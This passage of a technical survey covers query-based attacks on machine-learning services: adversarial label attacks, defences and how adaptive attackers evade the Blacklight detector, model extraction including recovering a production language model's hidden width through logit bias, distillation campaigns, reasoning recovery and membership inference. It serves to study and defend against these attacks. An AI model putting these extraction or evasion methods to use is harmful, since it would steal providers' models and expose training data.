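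Input size is not the only factor, because the method of Ilyas and colleagues needed more queries for the traffic signs than for ImageNet. It did even worse on handwritten digits, which have only 784 numbers each. Fewer than half of its attacks on them finished within 100,000 queries, despite a looser bound. The number of classes matters too. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) attacked two ResNet50 models that both take 32 by 32 pixel images. With 5,000 label-only queries, their method produced the chosen label for 81.0% of images when the model had 10 classes, but only 30.4% when it had 100.

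A developer who shrinks the input to make attacks harder would therefore be relying on a weak effect, and would probably lose accuracy.

### Query counts in 2026

The newest label-only attacks often don't estimate a gradient. They change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and search for the best combination of directions. They flip the direction for large blocks of the picture first, then for smaller ones, and keep a flip if it brings the boundary closer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, group neighbouring values in a similar way, which reduces the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

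They compared their method, DPAttack, with earlier ones on 200 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet50, with a bound of 0.05. Any wrong label counted as a success.

| Label-only attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

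HopSkipJump may be better than the results in its row. Its success rate fell from 23.0% with 3,000 queries to 21.0% with 5,000, which couldn't happen if the longer attacks continued the shorter ones.

Forcing a particular wrong label is still much harder. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues' method succeeded for 40.2% of pictures within 5,000 queries, while HopSkipJump succeeded for 35.5% and RayS for none. These attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.2, or 51 of 255 steps, which is easily visible. When the attacker had 30 example pictures of the target class instead of one, the success rate rose to 77.4%.

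Square Attack is the usual baseline when scores are available. It changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) gave it 2,500 queries per picture and a perturbation bound of 0.05, and counted any wrong label as a success. It fooled a WideResNet50, a convolutional network, on 98.4% of pictures and a MaxViT, a vision transformer, on 84.9%. According to *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), Square Attack's starting pattern was designed for convolutional networks and is inefficient on transformers, which may explain the difference.

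Scores therefore no longer seem to make a large difference for an attacker who accepts any wrong label, although these tests used different target models. *VisualJevBench* (2026) compares attacks with and without scores more directly, using models that return typed answers such as a probability or a box around an object. Its attack's average success rate was 12.12 percentage points lower without score feedback, under the same query budget.

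### Results on commercial services

Liu and colleagues also tested four image-labelling services, using only the top label each one returned and a bound of 0.05.

| Service | Success of ADBA | Success of DPAttack | Average queries for DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 20 |

The averages cover successful attacks only. The twenty queries here are not directly comparable with the 2.7 million of 2018, because Ilyas and colleagues needed one particular wrong label out of 1,000, whereas here any change to the top label was enough. Such a change is easier to cause when a service has thousands of overlapping labels. Applied literally, the measure would count a switch from "Dog" to "Dog Like Mammal" in the skiing picture as a success, though hardly any user would call it an error.

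Attackers can reduce the number of queries further by using local models, including copies of the target, which the next section covers. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 public models to prepare its perturbations and changed Google's top label for 91 of 100 pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries. *DP-TRAE* (2025) also started from a perturbation computed on a local model. It reports changing the top three categories on Baidu's service, a stricter goal than changing only one, for 92% of 50 pictures.

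These results are good evidence that an attacker can, with little effort, keep such services from returning the right label, for instance to get a picture past an automatic filter. They don't show that choosing what the service returns instead is also easy.

### Rounding and disguising scores

Rounding hides small differences between scores. In the toy example, all four scores round to 0.04 at two decimal places, so the attacker learns nothing from them. An attacker can respond by making larger changes to the input. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the first direction would give scores of about 0.07 and 0.01, which still differ after rounding.

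Random noise works in a similar way. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add noise to every incoming picture and find that the protection depends on the size of this noise relative to the changes the attacker tests. More noise protects better but causes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Other defences alter only the scores, not the picture or the label. One, AAA, makes scores rise when they should fall, so an attacker who follows them goes the wrong way. Fu and colleagues found that attackers could get around it by sometimes following the scores in reverse. Their own method, DLD, makes the published scores jump up and down as the true ones change, so neither direction is reliable. They tested each defence with the standard Square Attack and three variants designed to adapt to the defence. The table gives the share of pictures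 that the WideResNet50 still classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most damaging variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Random noise (stronger setting) | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

The first column starts at 100% because the researchers used only pictures that the model had classified correctly.

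DLD performs best here, but it makes the scores less useful to honest customers. With its published formula and default settings, it shrinks a gap of 5.9 between the two highest logits to 0.03. In a two-class model, this lowers the top score from 0.997 to 0.507. A clinic that sends every image scored below 0.95 to a person would then have to review this one, even though its original score was 0.997.

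DLD also has no effect on label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, because it never changes the label. An attacker can ignore the altered scores and use a method like DPAttack. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding noise inside the network instead, and claims that this protects against both score-based and label-only attacks.

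### Rate limits and robust training

Rate limits delay attacks that need many queries. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 requests per minute on its free tier and 10 per second by default on paid tiers. The label-only attack of 2018 would take 94 days per picture on the free tier and 75 hours on a paid one. An attack with 20 queries would take a minute on the free tier and two seconds on a paid one. Rate limits are therefore still useful against targeted attacks, but a limit low enough to stop the untargeted attacks that need the fewest queries would also stop ordinary customers.

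Adversarial training helps by making small perturbations less effective, however the attacker finds them. Against two adversarially trained CIFAR10 models, Yuan and colleagues' attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 5.7% of pictures after 5,000 queries, compared with 81.0% for the ordinary model. The protection is weaker when the attacker will accept any wrong label. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 1,000 queries, the best attack fooled adversarially trained models on 22.5% of CIFAR10 pictures and 50.5% of ImageNet pictures.

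This is the best-supported defence against query attacks that force a chosen label, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, as it did for the ResNet18 in the ATNet experiments.

Filtering the inputs is less effective. In *VisualJevBench*, methods such as JPEG compression and resizing intercepted 18% to 28% of successful attacks. Median filtering, which worked well against image-scaling attacks, was the most effective, but it turned 13.89% of correct answers about boxes into wrong ones.

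### Monitoring for similar queries

A query attacker sends many nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attacks by looking for these similar queries, and Blacklight made comparing queries fast enough for large services.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely so that tiny changes disappear. It then computes a hash for every short run of neighbouring values and keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. It flags a query if more than 25 of these hashes match the fingerprint of an earlier query. The comparison covers queries from all accounts, so opening a new account doesn't help an attacker.

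Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within 2 to 7 queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48 on average. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures were wrongly flagged. Blacklight regularly clears its records to save space. If it did so daily, an attacker who waited for the next reset after each rejection would still need about three years to complete an attack on one CIFAR10 picture, even with the fastest of the five attacks.

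Later evaluations, including Liu and colleagues' own, found that such systems can fail against attackers who adapt to them.

By 2026, researchers no longer considered Blacklight's original results conclusive. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists Blacklight among the defences that attackers have bypassed and proposes a replacement. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that the underlying weakness is comparing individual queries, which is easier to evade and more likely to flag honest users.

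Operators can make a detector stricter, but this causes more false alarms. When Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15, the false-alarm rate on CIFAR10 rose to 0.74%. At that rate, a service that receives a million pictures a day would wrongly reject 7,400 of them. The rate also depends on what customers send. Stills from a security camera in an empty corridor are nearly identical, so such a detector could mistake an ordinary customer for an attacker.

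## Model extraction and membership inference: what a classifier's answers disclose

The query attacks in the previous section aimed only to get one picture misclassified. Query access can also be enough to copy a classifier. In model extraction, an attacker uses the target model's answers to work out its weights or to train an imitation. In membership inference, the attacker uses the answers to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data.

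### Solving for a model's weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that simple models take very few queries to copy. Their easiest target was logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions such as whether an email is spam. For an input $x$ of $d$ numbers, the model returns the score

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

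The attacker doesn't know the $d$ weights in $w$ or the bias $\beta$, which makes $d+1$ unknowns. But every score can be turned back into a linear equation:

$$w\cdot x+\beta = \ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}$$

So $d+1$ queries are enough, provided that no equation follows from the others. With two inputs, the attacker needs three:

| Input | Score | ln(score / (1 − score)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
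| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | β = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | w₁ + β = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0 | w₂ + β = 0 |

The bias is 1 and the weights are 2 and −1. The attacker can now compute the model's answer to any input without sending another query.

The cost of copying a model depends on the number of inputs the model takes, not on how much data the owner used for training. Tramèr and colleagues copied their two-class models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices.

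A logistic model with $c$ classes has $c(d+1)$ unknowns. A program searches for weights that reproduce the collected answers, because no formula gives the solution directly. The same approach worked on a small neural network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns. After 11,125 queries, five per unknown, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test records.

### Copies of models on Amazon and BigML

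Tramèr and colleagues then attacked two commercial platforms where customers trained models on their own data. They used models in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

| Service | Model and data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
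| BigML | Decision tree, survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Every copy gave the same label as the original on all tested inputs. The digit model has 64 inputs and 10 classes, so the 650 queries equal $10 \times (64 + 1)$. The two attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents.

The census model took more work to extract because Amazon's default preprocessing replaced each number with the interval it fell into, and used the training data to set the limits of those intervals. The researchers found the limits by changing one input gradually and noting where the score jumped. The limits also revealed some statistics about a training set that the researchers were not supposed to see.

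Decision trees need a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence. On BigML, many leaves had a unique combination of label and confidence, so an attacker could tell which leaf an input had reached. If an attacker raises "size" from 0 to 100 and the combination changes at 40 and at 60, the tree must split on size at those two values.

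BigML also accepted inputs with missing values, which helped customers with gaps in their data, and for these it returned the answer from partway down the tree. Attackers could use these answers to extract a model with fewer queries. Extracting the credit model took 1,722 queries without incomplete inputs and 1,150 with them. For one tree trained on tax records, the number fell from 101,057 to 29,609.

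### Rounded scores and bare labels

Rounding the scores to two decimal places does little to protect the toy model. The three scores become 0.73, 0.95 and 0.50, and the attacker gets a bias of 0.99 and weights of 1.95 and −0.99. With one decimal place, the second score becomes 1.0 and its equation has no finite solution.

The experiments support this. On logistic models with several classes, rounding confidences to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did much better than one that used only labels. Rounding protected some trees more, because it gave different leaves the same confidence. On most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack.

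If the toy model returns only labels, the attacker can search for its decision boundary. The label is "yes" at (0, 0) and "no" at (−1, 0), and repeatedly halving the interval between them locates the crossing at (−0.5, 0). A second crossing, at (0, 1), determines the line. But weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 2 would produce the same line, so the attacker can reproduce every label without knowing the scores.

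Tramèr and colleagues measured how much more this costs:

| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | 108,200 |

These figures are averages over several datasets. For the two-class models, a method that needed fewer queries reached 99% agreement with 827 label-only queries. A copy of the neural network made from labels alone agreed with the original on 99.16% of test records, compared with more than 99.9% when the attacker had scores. The researchers doubted that anyone would save money by copying such a network from labels.

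### An unpublished width inside a language model

All these attackers knew what kind of model they were copying. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes follow-up work that also inferred settings and architecture. The clearest case on a commercial system is *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered an internal dimension that OpenAI had never published.

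A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Given a text, or prompt, it scores every token as a candidate for the next one. The vocabulary has $l$ tokens, about 100,000 for GPT-4. Just before the last layer, the model represents the prompt $p$ as a list $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the hidden width and is much smaller than $l$. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ with $l$ rows and $h$ columns to get the logits:

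$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the $h$ columns of $W$. It has $l$ entries but can vary in only $h$ independent directions. If the attacker puts the answers to $n$ prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$, and $H$ is the matrix of the corresponding hidden lists, then

$$Q = WH, \qquad \text{rank}(Q) \le h$$

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. It grows by one with each new prompt until it reaches $h$.

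For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden width of 2. The first prompt gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), and the second gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third gives (2, 1, 3, 3), which is twice the first plus the second. Every later answer will also be a linear combination of the first two, so the attacker concludes that the width is 2.

Real answers contain rounding errors, which make the rank look larger than it is. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values drop sharply. They tested this on six open models whose widths they could check. Five estimates were within one of the true width, including 8,192 for the largest LLaMA model. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was 757, below its nominal width of 768, because its hidden lists use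 only 757 dimensions.

### From five scores to the whole list

The researchers knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface gave the logarithms of the five highest softmax scores, but it let callers add a bias to chosen tokens, for instance to discourage a word. An attacker could use the bias to lift any token into the top five.

Let $R$ be the token that normally ranks first and $i$ a token that the attacker has raised by $B$. The two reported values, $y_R$ and $y_i$, contain the same softmax correction, which disappears when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

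$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before $B$, which doesn't follow from its definition.) One query compares four tokens with $R$, and repeating it with other tokens fills in the list. An attacker who wants only the width can stop after slightly more than $h$ tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
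|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered $W$ itself, except for an unknown $h$ by $h$ matrix that mixes its columns. No attacker can fully determine this matrix from the answers alone, because different versions of $W$, each with matching earlier layers, give identical outputs.

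The width gives some indication of a model's total size, which competitors might like to know, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

The attack would fail on many image classifiers because it needs more classes than hidden dimensions. The ResNet50 in several earlier experiments has 1,000 ImageNet classes and a final hidden width of 2,048, so the rank of its outputs stops at 1,000 and reveals only the number of classes. The attack would work on a ResNet18 with the same classes, which has a final hidden width of 512, if the model returned every score with enough precision.

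After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in ways that made the attack harder or more expensive. The paper describes these changes only as similar to the defences it lists. The simplest defence is to remove the bias option, but developers use it to control what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would keep some of that control. Another defence is to refuse requests that ask for both a bias and scores, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both.

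The attack still works when the interface returns no scores. The attacker can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the answer, and the bias needed shows how far its logit was below the top token's. The most efficient version took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the interface returned five scores. A provider can also add extra dimensions filled with random noise after training, so that the attacker overestimates the model's width.

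### Recovering deep networks from labels

Cryptographers have developed attacks that recover all the weights of a network. These attacks mostly target networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The decision boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces and bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. An attacker who sees only labels can trace the boundary, find the bends and calculate the neurons' weights from them.

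The first label-only attacks of this kind worked on networks with up to four neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes one that worked on a CIFAR10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and nearly a million parameters. The attack runs in polynomial time, which means that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size, far more slowly than exponential growth.

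Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that hard-label extraction takes polynomial time for deeper networks. Some neurons are almost always active, so they hardly ever cause a bend in the decision boundary, and a single one can block the attack until the attacker recovers its weights. The chance of seeing such a neuron switch falls exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues propose getting around the problem by working across several layers at once.

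According to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), the slowest part of the attack was sorting the bends by the neuron that causes them, and a new test speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude. Its experiments include a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for reading digits. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, both from September 2026, drop the assumption that the attacker already knows the architecture. The second deals with convolutional networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) aims to carry out the label-only attack from start to finish.

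Recovering every weight remains a threat mainly to small networks. A ResNet50 has about 25 million parameters and connections that skip layers. Language models are larger still, and Carlini and colleagues list further obstacles: the models take tokens, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts; they contain components, such as attention, that the methods don't handle; and their services return scores with limited precision.

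### Training an imitation

An attacker seldom needs the exact weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which requires the copy to behave like the target on every input, from accuracy, which requires it only to do the same job about as well. An attacker who wants an accurate imitation collects the target's answers and trains another model on them, which can have a different architecture. The earlier reprogramming experiment on Clarifai did this with 160 pictures for $0.20.

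Even an inexact copy of a classifier can help an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which a substitute network agreed with its target on only about 80% of inputs, yet adversarial examples made for the substitute often fooled the target too. The attacker can compute gradients on the substitute and avoid most of the queries counted in the previous section.

For language models, this technique is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own products. The dispute is over competitors doing it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy Model* (2026) breaks this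 down into over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. OpenAI described a campaign that spread its requests even more thinly. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on two days in July, or about four each. Limits per account would hardly slow either campaign.

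*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and claims that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Its details need some caution, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1.

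Outsiders can't check most of these accounts. OpenAI attributed part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American companies are accused of training on other people's data without permission. The companies' figures are good evidence that large-scale copying happens, but weaker evidence of who did it and how much the copies gained.

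### Hiding the reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic and OpenAI consider these steps especially valuable for training an imitation model, so both restrict access to them. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

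Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new measures cut harvested data by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The measures also have a commercial cost. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic acknowledges turning away significant revenue.

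Both companies measured how much reasoning attackers got, and OpenAI also studied how good an imitation they could train. It trained two copies of a student model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what users see, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it was ahead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and behind with less. OpenAI concludes that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The result also suggests that an imitator can get quite far with the ordinary output.

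### Membership inference

A model often gives higher scores to records from its training data than to similar records outside that data, because it has partly memorised the training records. The toy model might give "cat" 0.99 for a photograph it trained on and 0.84 for a new one. This matters when a person's presence in the training set is sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the data learns the diagnosis.

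An attacker has to know what counts as an unusually high score. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues trained "shadow" models on data similar to the target's. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could train a second classifier to distinguish the score vectors for those records from the score vectors for other records. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records each, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% on Google's platform and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

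Predicted labels alone can be enough to infer whether a record was in a classifier's training data. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) altered each record slightly and checked whether the label changed. The label tends to be less likely to change if the model was trained on the record. The attack did about as well as attacks that used confidence scores.

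The early accuracy figures overstate the usual danger because half of the tested records came from the training set. Suppose instead that only 1,000 of 100,000 candidates were in the training set, and that the attack is right 94% of the time for both groups. It would correctly flag 940 training records and wrongly flag 5,940 others. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore argued for counting how many training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging almost no others. By that standard many older attacks did poorly, but a better one could still identify some training records with confidence, often unusual ones.

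The evidence of risk from membership inference is weaker for large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* that strong attacks did better than guessing but had only modest success under realistic conditions. As of 2026, the evidence is strongest for classifiers that have memorised a small training set, and for the unusual records in it.

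Extracting a model can also expose its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face recogniser for 40 people, then searched for the image that the copy scored highest for each person. They got recognisable faces of all 40. The same search on the original model would have taken about 800,000 queries.

The best-supported defence against membership inference is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. Differential privacy doesn't prevent extraction. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model whose weights are all set to zero, regardless of the training data, is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover its weights.

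### What restricting the output buys

Every reduction in the output takes something from honest users, so it should be judged by what it has prevented in tests.

| Restriction | What honest users lose | Measured effect on extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with four or five decimals | Almost nothing | None on logistic models |
| Scores with two or three decimals | The order of very close classes | Weaker attack, still much better than with labels only |
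| Only the five highest scores | Scores for unlikely classes | Didn't protect the language models while callers could add a bias |
| No bias together with scores | Some control over generated text | Attack about ten times more expensive |
| Label only | Their own thresholds | 50 to 100 times as many queries for logistic models |

Rounding scores to two decimals is a reasonable default, since a clinic that reviews everything scored below 0.95 can keep working almost as before. But the benefit is small, and rounding gives no protection against someone who trains a copy of the model on its predicted labels.

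Returning only the top k classes probably protects an ordinary image classification service from model extraction better than top-k output protected OpenAI's models, because callers can't force a chosen class into the results. It does not reliably protect against membership inference, which works even when the service returns only a single label.

Returning only labels is the defense that hurts users most, and how much it protects a model depends on the model's size. For the digit model on Amazon, it would raise the attacker's cost from 7 cents to $6.50, and the 65,000 queries would still take less than two hours. That is very little protection for an owner who hopes to earn more than that from the model. The extra queries matter more for a deep network, but an attacker is likely to train an imitation of it anyway.

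Removing options that few customers use is often a better trade-off. When the service rejected incomplete inputs, extracting the tree trained on tax records took more than three times as many queries, and customers with complete data would lose nothing. Monitoring is harder than for the attacks in the previous section, because a detector that looks for nearly identical queries would miss the basic attack on logistic models, whose inputs are random and can arrive in a single batch.
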